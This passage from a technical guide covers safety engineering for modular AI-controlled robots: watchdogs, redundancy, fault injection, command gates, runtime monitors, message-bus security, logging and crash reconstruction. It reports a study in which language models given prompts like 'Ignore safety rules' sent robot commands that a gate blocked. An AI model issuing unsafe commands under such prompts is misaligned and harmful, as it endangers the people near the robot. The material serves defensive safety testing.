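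Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time from crossing the light curtain to standstill at about 1.1 seconds, but their figures add up to that only with the normal radio delay. With the full 192-millisecond delay, the total is about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed assumed in the safety standard ISO 13855, covers about 2 metres in that time. The whole work area measures 3 metres by 1.5 metres.

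A humanoid can also be in a position where it can't stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops from many moments in a task and trained a network to predict which would succeed. The robot can then start its fallback controller before it reaches a position where the stop would probably fail.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), the robot also chooses between stopping upright and falling under control. The system stopped safely in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated starts, which leaves about 6,500 failures. Ding and colleagues consider such predictions useful but point out that they don't provide the failure probability a safety certificate requires.

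The small controllers on the motors need their own watchdogs in case the motor board itself fails. If it does, the controllers can switch to damping, in which each motor resists movement, so the robot still falls, but more slowly.

Each part of the robot may need a different safe state. A hand holding hot coffee should stay closed, while a hand closed around someone's fingers should open. If the cameras have failed, the motor board may be unable to distinguish these cases, so limiting the grip force from the start helps.

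### Redundancy and voting

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job. Suppose either of two motor boards is enough, and each is down 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.001² of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But if one board signals the elbow to bend and the other signals it to straighten, the motor controllers can't determine which is right. With three boards, they can follow the two that agree.

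The calculation changes when failures have a common cause. Ding and colleagues assume, as a conservative value for pairs of safety components, that 10 percent of dangerous failures affect both. The last column applies the same share to downtime:

| Arrangement | Yearly downtime if failures are independent | Yearly downtime if 10% is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One board | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Two boards, either is enough | 32 seconds | 53 minutes |
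| Three boards, two must agree | 95 seconds | 54 minutes |

Almost all the remaining downtime then comes from causes the boards share. Giving the second board its own voltage converter, cable and network switch would help more than adding a third board. The three-board system has slightly more downtime than the two-board one because it needs two working boards, but two of its boards can outvote a third that sends wrong commands.

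Separate boards don't protect against an error in software they share. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a route planner that crashed when several obstacles approached the robot, because one of its functions couldn't handle a line whose start and end were the same point. A second copy on another board would also crash if it received the same obstacle data. Running a different program on each board can avoid this, but developers then have to write and maintain both.

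Voting is harder with neural networks because three vision models rarely output exactly the same cup position. The voter has to allow some difference or take the middle value. If the models output 41.2, 41.5 and 78.0 centimetres, the middle value, 41.5, is still usable. The models must use images from the same moment, or a moving cup will look like a disagreement. Three models trained on the same pictures may also all mistake the same blue cup for the green one, in which case voting won't detect the error.

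The voter can also fail. If each motor controller has its own simple voter, a fault in one voter affects only one joint, though an error in the program they share could still affect every joint.

### Faults found in real robot software

To find out what goes wrong between modules, Chen and colleagues searched the bug reports of ten open-source ROS projects. They identified 364 interaction bugs, meaning bugs in how software modules, hardware and surroundings work together. They examined a random sample of 121:

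| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Between modules: wrong names, connections or parameters | 30 |
| Between modules: timing, states or callback scheduling | 30 |
| Between modules: message fields missing, wrong or misread | 17 |
| Between modules: other | 6 |
| Hardware: poor management, wrong interface or differences between devices | 18 |
| Surroundings: faulty collision detection | 9 |
| Surroundings: planning, sensor processing or unexpected conditions | 11 |

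Many of these bugs leave every board and cable working. In one group of eight, modules used different names for the same channel, so a subscriber waited for messages that never arrived, just as it would if the publisher had crashed.

Among the 86 bugs whose effects the team could identify, software crashes were the most common single effect, with 27 cases. Some crashes spread to modules that depended on the crashed one. Another seven bugs kept the robot from ending an action properly. In one case, an unhandled error left a robot stuck on its last velocity command, so it kept moving. A watchdog on the motor board would have stopped the robot if the commands had ceased, but not if another program had kept repeating the last one.

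Self-driving software has similar problems. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, classified 1,331 bug fixes in two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware, by type of repair. Path planning accounted for 22.9 percent of the fixes, data flow for 13.6 percent, configuration for 7.3 percent and module integration for 6.5 percent. Integration accounted for 12.4 percent of the fixes in Apollo and 4.6 percent in Autoware.

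The study included only fixes that changed a single file, which probably leaves out some of the larger integration problems, but it doesn't leave out all of them. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), an earlier study of 221 bugs in seven ROS systems found that failures often involved several communicating modules even when the fix was in one file.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, a driver-assistance system. About 31 percent concerned the interface with different car models, and 26 percent concerned planning and control.

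These studies count bugs that developers reported and fixed, and give little information about how often each one stops a robot in use. Loose cables and failed power supplies rarely appear in a software project's bug reports. A team therefore has to get the 99.9 percent in the availability calculation from its own records rather than from these studies. The studies do suggest that a test plan should cover much more than unplugging boards.

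### A fault-injection plan

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how the system responds. The plan below uses the limits from the worked examples, and an engineer should run it for each module in turn. A robot that could fall needs a support harness for these tests.

| Fault | How to cause it | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug the board | Cut its power | The watchdog acts within 70 ms; a hand moving at 1 m/s stops within 17 cm; the robot stays standing unless the motor board failed |
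| Unplug the link | Pull the network cable while the board keeps running | The same response; the motors never follow two controllers at once |
| Delay | Hold messages for 50, 100 and 200 ms | The hand never acts on a cup position more than 100 ms old |
| Drop | Lose 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of messages, then all messages for 300 ms | Two lost heartbeats in a row cause no stop; three do; no queue of old images follows |
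| Freeze the module | Stop its main loop but leave its other threads running | The motor board notices the unchanged counter shortly after 100 ms |
| Freeze the data | Resend the last result with a rising counter | The motor board rejects the result by its exposure time |
| Wrong values | Shift the cup position by 5 cm, or report a successful grasp with an empty hand | A second check catches the error, or the team records it as one the robot can't detect |
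| Restart | Restart the module while the hand is moving | The robot carries out no old command and moves again only after a new goal or a person's approval |

The right response also depends on the module. The robot can finish delivering the cup if the language board stops, but the arm should hold still if the vision board stops. The team should write down the expected response for each board before the test, so that nobody counts a lucky outcome as a pass.

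Engineers can inject most of these faults in software. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes an extra ROS 2 module that sits between a sensor and its subscribers and corrupts, drops or delays messages, and a script that stops other modules to imitate crashes. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting for an Autonomous Racing Stack* (2025) describes using a settings file to add delays, offsets, noise or repeated values to individual message fields. An extra module adds some delay itself, so engineers should first run the robot with that module passing messages on unchanged.

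Pausing a module's whole process in Linux is a poor way to test a freeze, because it also stops the middleware's background threads, so the failure looks like a crash. To imitate a real hang, an engineer can add an endless wait inside the module's main callback.

It's also worth checking that the intended fault reached the robot. In *Alpha* (2026), a test system for robot arms driven by language models, the experimenters requested sensor delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. Each produced the same 2.5-centimetre error in a block's position, because the stored history of observations limited the actual delay. Someone who looked only at the requested delays might conclude that the robot could tolerate 1.5 seconds.

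Each fault needs many trials, spread over different moments such as reaching, closing the hand, carrying and taking a step. It takes 59 trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. Most of these trials can run in simulation, but the real robot still needs some with its own cables, switches and power supplies, because a simulator includes only the shared causes of failure that someone thought to model.

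## Checking commands before they reach the motors

A watchdog can stop a robot when a module goes silent, but a module that is running normally can still send a harmful command. A command gate sits between the AI modules and the motors and can block or limit commands. On the cup-fetching robot, the gate would receive every movement command the arm policy sends and pass on only those that meet its rules.

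A robot run by one large network can also have a gate between the network and the motors. But that gate can check only joint targets, which don't show whether the hand is reaching for a cup or a knife. In a system split into modules, engineers can also check the plan before the arm moves, if the modules exchange it in a readable form. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for checks at both levels. A "decision gate" screens plans, and if it blocks one, the planner must find another or ask the user. An "action gate" limits the motor commands, whichever plan they came from.

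### Where the gate belongs

The gate should have its own board and power supply, so that a crash or overload in the AI modules can't disable it. It also needs its own sensors. If the gate relied on the vision module for the distance to a person, and the vision module misclassified that person as a coat stand, the gate would approve an unsafe movement. The motors should accept commands only from the gate. A program that merely subscribes to the command topic receives each command at about the same time as the motors, which is too late to stop it.

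In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a small rover that checks a neural network's driving commands before they reach the motors. The network runs on a Linux system that also has the camera and an internet connection. A second, stripped-down Linux system has no internet access but controls the laser scanner and the only connection to the motors. It sends the network three distances, receives a speed and a turning rate, and checks both before passing them on.

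The two systems share one chip, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart by dividing the hardware between them. Sharing a chip saves space and power, and more than 99 percent of round trips between the systems took 10 microseconds or less. But one power failure would stop both. Nesti and colleagues also report that dividing the ports and processor cores took several attempts, and that the link between the systems was hard to combine with ROS 2.

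### What the gate checks

| Check | Example rule | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Seven finite numbers for a seven-joint arm | An invalid value from dividing zero by zero |
| Freshness | The image behind the command is less than 100 ms old | A reach towards the cup's old position |
| Speed and force | The hand stays below 1 m/s and grips gently | A fast swing or a crushing grip |
| Allowed zones | The hand stays 8 cm away from the stove | A short cut across a hot pan |
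| Sequence | The arm folds before the robot walks | An outstretched arm hitting a door frame |
| Permission | Only the arm policy can send arm commands | A command from the language module |

*PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software framework for robots, includes most of these checks and adds limits on acceleration and on how often commands arrive. Depending on the rule, it rejects the command, halts the robot or reduces the command to an allowed value.

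The format check has to come first. In standard computer arithmetic, comparing an invalid value ("not a number") with any limit returns false. A gate that rejects commands when the speed is greater than 1 would therefore let an invalid speed through.

The designer also has to decide what replaces a refused command. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a robot that comes within 8 centimetres of a forbidden zone receives zeros instead of the proposed movement. On a single-arm robot, all seven numbers in the command become zero, including the one for the gripper. A designer who copies this rule should check what a zero does to a gripper holding a cup, and make sure that an arm already inside the zone can still move out. *PaCo-VLA* (2026), which controls arms that press against objects, can instead hold still, retreat or make a safety stop.

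Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, tested a gate that checked commands from four large language models to a wheeled robot. The gate limited the robot to 1 metre a second and allowed the models to use only certain topics and actions. The team gave each model ten prompts such as "Ignore safety rules", ten times each. GPT-5.2 issued at least one command that the gate refused in 9 percent of its trials, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 43 percent. None of the refused commands reached the robot.

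That result shows that the gate enforced its own rules, but it doesn't show that the rules were sufficient. The team counted violations from the gate's log, so the count would leave out any dangerous command that broke no rule. Cardenas and colleagues say that avoiding collisions requires further layers, although they provide an optional check that blocks forward motion within 35 centimetres of an obstacle.

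Refusing commands can also leave a robot stuck. The gate returned a reason with each refusal, but in 19 percent of failed tasks the model kept sending the same blocked command. The team plans to fix this by limiting retries.

### A speed limit based on distance

Suppose the gate measures the distance d to the nearest person. The robot should be able to stop before contact even if that person walks towards it:

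vT + v²/(2a) + u(T + v/a) + m ≤ d

Here v is the robot's speed, T the delay between the measurement and the start of braking, a the braking deceleration, u the person's walking speed and m a margin for measurement error. The first two terms are the distances the robot covers before and during braking. The third is the distance the person covers in the same time. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

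v = √((aT + u)² + 2a(d − m − uT)) − (aT + u)

If d is no greater than m + uT, the robot has to stand still. With braking at 5 metres per second squared, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second and a margin of 10 centimetres, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Speed limit with a 100 ms delay | Speed limit with a 300 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.57 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.34 m/s | 0.62 m/s |
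| 0.5 m | 0.51 m/s | 0 |
| 0.3 m | 0.09 m/s | 0 |

At 1 metre, the longer delay cuts the permitted speed by more than half. The gate can therefore let the robot move much faster if the gate has its own fast sensor and doesn't have to wait for the slow model. But under this rule the robot could never hand someone a cup, because its hand would have to stop 26 centimetres away. Handovers need a separate rule that allows very slow contact and limits force.

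The rover has a simpler rule with three zones. The gate limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres a second in the outer zone and 1 metre a second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, the gate stops the rover until a person confirms that it can continue. Nesti and colleagues set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so a data sheet would have overstated how well the rover could brake. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the gate triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner cycle.

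### Handing over to a simpler controller

A gate that only refuses commands can leave the motors with none, and a balancing robot would then fall. The Simplex arrangement adds a substitute controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which can be a neural network and doesn't need to guarantee anything
- a high-assurance controller, which keeps the robot stable and safe, possibly with worse performance
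- a decision module, which switches between them.

The high-assurance controller doesn't need to be able to do the robot's job. If an arm is carrying coffee, the controller might only slow the arm and hold the cup level.

Nesti and colleagues also built a Simplex system for a motorised pendulum that a neural network balances upright. Its high-assurance controller multiplies the pendulum's deviation from upright by fixed numbers. The decision module has to switch while this controller can still recover the pendulum, so the team estimated the set of recoverable states. They combined the two angles and two rotation speeds into a list x and calculated an instability index:

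index = xᵀPx

P is a four-by-four table of weights, chosen to make the region where the index is below 1 as large as possible while keeping every state in it recoverable. The decision module switches to the simple controller when the index reaches 1. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. It repeats the check every 2 milliseconds and looks for missing or late outputs from the network. When someone pushed the pendulum in a test, the network drove it towards instability and the simple controller brought it back under control.

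The system does not fully guarantee stability, because a bad command could in principle take the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. To prevent this, the decision module should predict the next state instead of testing the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited, and report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that the complex controller gets only as much freedom as the estimated region of recoverable states allows. If a cautious estimate makes that region too small, the simple controller takes over when it doesn't need to. A safety filter avoids full handovers by adjusting each command. For example, *VLSA* (2025) changes a vision-language-action model's unsafe movements as little as it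 can while keeping the arm clear of obstacles. But Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, in which commands alternate rapidly.

Simplex is harder to apply to a walking humanoid whose balance program is a neural network, as in Figure's Helix 02. The designer would need a second balance controller that engineers can verify, and would have to show that it can take over mid-step.

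### Turning a written rule into a monitor

A speed limit needs only the current command, but a sequence rule depends on several messages. Runtime verification tools turn such a rule into a monitor, a program that checks it while the robot runs. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, describe how a set of tools developed with NASA does this:

1. An engineer writes the rule in a restricted form of English, which allows only one interpretation.
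2. A tool called FRET translates it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.
3. Two further tools, Ogma and Copilot, turn the logic into C code with predictable timing.
4. Ogma packages the code as a ROS 2 module, which reads the relevant topics, runs the check when new data arrives and publishes any violation.

This monitor reports violations but can't block them, whereas ROSMonitoring can do both. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how an engineer lists the channels to watch in a configuration file, from which the tool generates a monitor. The monitor sends each message to a separate program, the oracle, which contains the rule and returns a verdict. In logging mode, messages continue to their destination whatever the verdict. In filtering mode, the monitor holds each message until the verdict arrives and blocks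 any that break the rule.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, added support for ROS 2 actions and tested it on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Its navigation software doesn't check where the arm is, and its arm software doesn't check whether the robot is driving. One of the rules connecting them was:

G(arm request ⇒ not navigation active)

G means "at every moment". The monitor treats navigation as active from when a navigation goal is accepted until the navigation software reports that navigation has ended. Without the monitor, the robot moved its arm while driving and, in another run, released a box it was carrying. With the monitor, the robot refused both requests and kept driving.

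To block an action, the monitor drops the message and returns a formal refusal, because the sender would otherwise keep waiting for an answer. If the receiving module has already accepted the goal, the monitor has to send a request to cancel it.

In both scenarios, the rules worked in the cases they were written for, but these tests don't measure a detection rate. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay separately, using very short actions that calculated a series of numbers. With one sender and one receiver, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. Across all settings, the median run took 6.5 times as long with monitoring as without, largely because the actions were so short. The oracle in this benchmark approved everything without evaluating a rule, so a real rule could add more delay.

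A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters for a grasp that takes several seconds, but it matters more for a fast policy that issues a target every 5 milliseconds. A small compiled program on the gate board would be a better way to check commands against the speed and force limits, since it doesn't have to send each command to another program and wait.

Monitors can also give wrong results when messages arrive out of order. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues monitored a drone's battery system, in which one module published the charge and another published a status based on it. The status often reached the monitor before the matching charge, so the monitor wrongly reported violations in every run. Sorting the messages by publication time removed the errors, but the monitor then had to hold messages until it had at least one from every channel. One channel carried no messages until the battery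 fell to 40 percent, so messages from the others piled up. A command gate can't wait that long, and on separate boards the sorting would also depend on synchronised clocks.

### Protecting the message bus

The permission check works only if the gate can identify the sender. *SROS2* (2022) explains that DDS by default lets any program join the network without proving its identity. A stranger's laptop on the robot's Wi-Fi could then watch the camera feed, publish arm commands or send false heartbeats that hide a vision board crash.

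SROS 2 is a set of tools for turning on the security functions of DDS. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes three of them:

- Authentication proves who is sending. Each participant holds a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the other.
- Access control limits what each participant can do. For example, only the arm policy could publish proposed movements, and only the gate could publish on the topic that the motor board reads.
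- Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages or recording them and sending them again.

These functions verify a command's source, but not whether the command is sensible. An intruder who takes over the vision board can use its keys. Encryption also takes processor time, so the team should repeat its delay measurements with security turned on.

This protection covers only DDS traffic. A robot that uses Zenoh needs Zenoh's own security settings, and on an ordinary CAN bus any device can send a message with any identifier. The gate should therefore be the only computer wired to the motor bus.

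Security researchers who examined commercial robots have reported services open to anyone on the network and secret keys shared by many robots. A buyer should ask which protections are turned on, and test them by trying to publish a harmless command from an unauthorised computer.

A gate can limit the damage if an intruder gets in. Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack by doubling the speeds their neural network requested, up to a maximum of 2 metres a second. The gate slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the course. They reported only one run of this test, and the simulated intruder had no access to the system that contained the gate.

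### Which module has the final say

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEROS* that a robot should have exactly one decision-maker, which they call the agent, because having several can leave it unclear which is in control. The agent holds the robot's goals and memory, and it uses vision, grasping and other skills as tools that can't set their own goals. The researchers accept that separate decision-makers can respond faster and contain faults better, and that nobody has yet properly compared the two designs on the same task.

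The agent in AEROS decides what to do, but a separate layer of rules can refuse any action. Qin and colleagues tested this layer in simulation with 18 kinds of request, such as one to use a forbidden knife, and repeated each 100 times. The layer blocked every invalid request and allowed every valid one, taking less than 0.01 milliseconds per check. Qin and colleagues stress that this accuracy follows from how they wrote the rules. Because the same request always gets the same answer, the repetitions add little evidence.

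If the agent crashes, the whole system halts, because nothing else has the authority to continue. Qin and colleagues suggest a watchdog that restarts the agent from a saved state. A walking robot can't wait for a restart, so it would also need a motor board that can bring it to a safe state without input from the agent.

*LEASH* (2026) lets the planner move the robot only under temporary leases. Each gate grants a lease that covers only the current task, action or monitored operation. However, the gates are AI models that use the same written safety policy as the planner, so they could misinterpret a rule in the same way.

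On the cup-fetching robot, the language module could choose the goal and the arm policy could choose the movement, while the gate could block either. The motor controllers would enforce their own limits on force and joint angle, which even the gate couldn't override. A person's emergency stop would override all the modules, and only a person could release it.

Testing this order on the robot itself is worthwhile because software can differ from its design. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* describes timeouts, error handling and recovery, but acknowledges that the released code contains none of them.

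### What a gate can't do

A gate stops forbidden movements, but not permitted movements made for the wrong reason. If the robot fetches the blue cup instead of the green one, but moves slowly and stays far from anyone, all its commands pass. They also pass if it gently puts a cup of hot coffee within a toddler's reach.

The text of a command doesn't show whether it is safe in a particular scene, so LEASH gives its first gate the camera images along with the instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, puts the rate of checks by language and vision-language models at about one a second, which is fast enough to screen a plan but too slow to check each motor command.

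A gate can also let through a command that looks normal but that the policy computed from a bad image. *ActFovea* (2026) therefore checks the policy's inputs by comparing the motion in the camera images with the arm's actual movement. When images arrived late, this check raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points.

Like any other board, the gate can fail and add to the robot's downtime. The motor controllers need to enter the safe state when messages from the gate stop, because a robot that carried on without its gate would have no protection. A slow gate also lowers the speed limit given by the formula. At 1 metre from a person, an extra 50 milliseconds of delay reduces the limit from 1.34 to 1.13 metres a second.

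False stops pressure a team to loosen the rules. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have stopped it too often in a corridor 2 metres wide. They considered this safe because the network's normal top speed is 1 metre a second. But they had tested the front zones at close to 3 metres a second, the motors' maximum, and a faulty or hijacked network could command that speed beside a wall too.

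## Recording messages and reconstructing what happened

When a robot hurts someone or fetches the wrong cup, engineers depend on data it stored at the time to work out what each module received, what it sent and what the motors did. If the robot has several boards, that data is stored in several places and may be incomplete or out of order.

### What to store

| Item | Example | What an engineer can find out |
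|---|---|---|
| Messages | Cup position 412: x, y, z, confidence | What the modules exchanged |
| Send and receive times | Sent at 20 ms, received at 22 ms | Whether the message was late |
| Inputs used | Arm target 9031 came from position 412 | Which data led to the movement |
| Lost messages | The arm module never received 414 | Whether the arm acted on old data |
| Versions | Model weights, message definitions, speed limits | Whether a later test uses the same system |
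| Gate decisions | Target 9032 cut from 1.3 to 1 m/s | Whether the gate worked |
| Executed commands | Measured hand speed 0.8 m/s | What the robot did |

Teams can easily leave out the last two. Suppose the arm policy requests 1.3 metres a second, the gate reduces that to 1, and a motor controller's force limit holds the hand to 0.8. An engineer who has only the policy's messages would conclude that the hand moved at 1.3. The executed commands travel over the field bus, so they reach a ROS 2 recording only if the program that operates the bus also publishes them.

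ROS 2 recordings include the name of the ROS release, according to a ROS 2 changelog, but the team has to add the versions of its neural networks and the gate's limits. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies a version better than a file name does, because it changes whenever the contents do, even if the name stays the same.

### How ROS 2 records messages

The standard recording tool is Rosbag2, and its files are called bags. ROS 2's *Rosbag2* page and related documents describe how it works:

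1. The recorder looks for topics on the network and subscribes to them. It keeps looking, so it also finds topics that appear later.
2. It adapts its delivery settings to those of each publisher. ROS 2's *rosbag2* guide explains that incompatible reliability or durability settings would prevent it from receiving anything.
3. It collects incoming messages in memory. Since the Jazzy release, it has saved both the sent and the received time of each message, according to ROSCon's *Jazzy Jalisco rosbag2 updates and new features*.
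4. It writes the messages to disk, by default in a format called MCAP. Foxglove's *MCAP as the ROS 2 Default Bag Format*, from the company behind the format, points out that each file includes the message definitions. An engineer can therefore decode an old bag after the team has changed a definition.

The recorder is another subscriber, so its copy can differ from what a module received. A recorder on the vision board may get every cup position while the arm board loses some to interference. If its disk is too slow, the recorder can also drop messages that the arm board received. The received time in the bag is when the recorder got the message, so an engineer can't use it to tell when the arm module got it.

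A recording can also have gaps at the start, because until the recorder finds a topic, it misses anything modules publish there. A team can avoid some of these gaps by giving the recorder a fixed list of topics to subscribe to before their publishers exist.

Changing the publisher's settings may not prevent losses in the recorder. A developer on a ROS help forum had set a publisher to keep all its messages, but the recorder still dropped some. The solution posted by simong (2021) was to set the recorder itself to keep every message and request reliable delivery. However, reliable delivery to several receivers slowed Fast DDS badly in the wired benchmark.

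Rosbag2 can now publish counts of the messages it has lost, once a second by default. These counts don't include messages lost by the arm module, so each module has to check for gaps in the message numbers it receives and log them itself.

### How recording changes the robot

ROS 2 lists four reasons why a recorder may drop messages at high data rates: too little network capacity, a busy processor, slow storage, and the work of converting messages to and from bytes. The same problems can delay the robot's own modules.

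Two uncompressed 640 by 480 cameras, for example, send 442 Mbit/s to the vision board. A recorder on a third board needs its own copy, which brings the total leaving the camera board to 884 Mbit/s and nearly fills a gigabit link. Turning on recording to investigate late images may therefore delay some of them. If the team tests with recording on and sells the robot with it off, or the other way round, it has measured delays on a different system from the one it sells.

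Running the recorder in the same process as the camera module keeps images off the network, but a crash in that process would also stop the recording just when the engineer most needs it. A separate recorder process on each board is a reasonable compromise. It also keeps images off the network, but it leaves the engineer with several bags, each timed by a different clock.

### Storage for one hour

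The table uses data rates from the worked examples, with four-byte numbers for plans and targets. The figure of 50 bytes per gate decision is an estimate, and the totals leave out file headers.

| Data | Size and rate | One hour |
|---|---|---|
| One 640 × 480 camera, uncompressed | 921,600 bytes, 30 a second | 99.5 GB |
| The same camera, compressed ten to one | 92,160 bytes, 30 a second | 10 GB |
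| Motor bus | 16 bytes for each of 30 motors, 1,000 times a second | 1.7 GB |
| Motion plans | 21,600 bytes, 3 a second | 0.23 GB |
| Arm targets | 120 bytes, 200 a second | 0.09 GB |
| Gate decisions | 50 bytes, 200 a second | 0.04 GB |
| Latent vectors | 1,024 bytes, 8 a second | 0.03 GB |
| Cup positions | 30 bytes, 30 a second | 0.003 GB |

An hour of recording takes about 12 GB with compressed images, so a one-terabyte drive fills up in 83 hours. With uncompressed images, an hour takes about 102 GB and the drive fills up in less than ten hours. The ARMAR recordings, at 36 megabytes a second, take about 130 GB an hour. Everything except the images fits into 2.1 GB.

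A team can therefore record the small messages continuously and treat the images differently. Rosbag2's snapshot mode keeps only the latest messages in memory and writes them to disk when another program requests it. Thirty seconds of all the data in the table, with compressed images, takes about 100 MB, or up to 200 MB because the recorder uses two buffers. The gate could request a snapshot whenever it rejects a command, and the watchdog could do so whenever a heartbeat is late.

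In this mode, the buffer is lost if the recording board loses power, so at least the small messages should go to disk as they arrive. A snapshot may also lack information that a module published only once, such as the map of the kitchen, but Rosbag2 has an option to copy the last such message into each new file.

### Why separate boards have no common "now"

Even synchronised clocks differ slightly, so sorting the boards' combined log entries by time can put an effect before its cause. In this invented example, an engineer has merged two logs:

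| Time in the log | Board | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14 ms | Arm | Received cup position 412 |
| 16 ms | Arm | Sent new target, computed from position 412 |
| 20 ms | Vision | Sent cup position 412 |
| 30 ms | Arm | Sent status message 77 |
| 41 ms | Vision | Received status message 77 |

According to the recorded times, the arm turned towards the cup's new position 4 milliseconds before the vision board reported it. Without the message numbers, an engineer might conclude that the arm policy had found the cup in its own images. But the arm can't have received message 412 before the vision board sent it, so the vision board's clock must be at least 6 milliseconds ahead. Message 77, which went from the arm to the vision board, shows that the clock is at most 11 milliseconds ahead. The engineer can therefore subtract between 6 and 11 milliseconds from the vision board's times, even though nobody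 measured the clocks during the run.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined this kind of ordering, now called causal order, in 1978. One event comes before another if:

- both happened on the same board, and that board's log has them in this order
- the first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt
- a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If no chain connects two events in either direction, neither can have influenced the other through messages. Their order is then unknown unless the timestamps differ by more than the clock error.

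Causal order has two limits on a robot. A chain from a message to a movement shows only that the message could have affected the movement, so the log should include the inputs each module used. Causal order also misses physical effects that don't involve a message. If the hand bumps the kettle and the camera records it sliding, no message connects the bump to the image, so ordering them requires well-synchronised clocks.

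### Consistent snapshots

An engineer may also want to know the state of the whole robot at one moment, such as which goals were active when the arm stopped. Asking every board to save its state at the same clock time can produce a combined record of a state that never existed. If the language board saves just before it sends "fetch the green cup" and the arm board saves just after receiving it, the combined record shows the arm with a goal that no board has sent.

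A snapshot is consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. A message can be recorded as sent but not received, such as a goal from the language board to the arm, because the message may have been in transit. The snapshot then has to include it.

K. Mani Chandy and Lamport published a way to take such snapshots in 1985:

1. One board saves its state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels.
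2. When another board receives its first marker, it saves its state before handling any further messages, and sends markers on its own outgoing channels.
3. That board then stores whatever arrives on each of its other incoming channels until a marker arrives there too. These messages were on their way when the snapshot began.
4. The first board does the same on its incoming channels.

The method assumes that channels deliver every message in order, so it doesn't suit best-effort topics, where a marker could get lost. For a robot, building the snapshot from the logs afterwards is usually easier. The engineer picks a point in each board's log and checks the message numbers. If the arm had received message 412 by its chosen point but the vision board had sent messages only up to 411 by its own, the engineer moves one of the points.

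### What a replay reproduces

Rosbag2 replays a bag by publishing its recorded messages again, and the modules receive them much as they would on the robot. An engineer can give a new vision module the images from the day of a failure and see whether it still confuses the two cups. The engineer has to leave the recorded cup positions out of the replay, or two sources will publish on the same topic. The engineer should also disconnect the motors, because a replayed command can move a real arm.

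By default, Rosbag2 plays messages in the order the recorder received them, and it merges multiple bags by those receive times. With one recorder per board, the merge can reproduce the error in the example above and deliver the arm's target before the cup position it was based on. Rosbag2 can also order messages by the time they were sent, but those times come from the senders' clocks, so neither order is dependable until the engineer has corrected the clocks.

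During replay, the modules need the recorded time as well as the recorded messages. A gate that rejects images more than 100 milliseconds old would reject every image recorded last month if it used today's clock. ROS 2 modules can instead take the time from a clock topic, which the replay has to supply.

Even then, a replay can differ from the original run. The slow model might take 110 milliseconds per image on the robot but 90 on the engineer's computer, so in the replay it finishes earlier and picks up different images. If the robot logged the numbers of the images the model used, an engineer can pause Rosbag2 and publish messages one at a time to give the model exactly those images. This removes the timing differences, so the replay won't reproduce any fault that timing caused.

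Many policies and language models also make random choices, which are another source of differences. Saving the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes these choices repeatable in principle. But a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. That can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the sentence may then be different. Before crediting a new version with an improvement, it helps to replay the unchanged system several times to see how much its output varies.

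A recording also doesn't change in response to new actions. If a new arm policy turns the arm left where the old one turned it right, the next recorded image still shows the arm on the right, so the policy chooses its next movement from an image that doesn't match its last one. An engineer can therefore use a replay to test a vision module over a whole recording, but can test an arm policy for only a few movements before needing a simulator.

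### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's logs to reconstruct the last seconds. The main steps, from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), were:

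| Seconds before impact | Uber's software classified her as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
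| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
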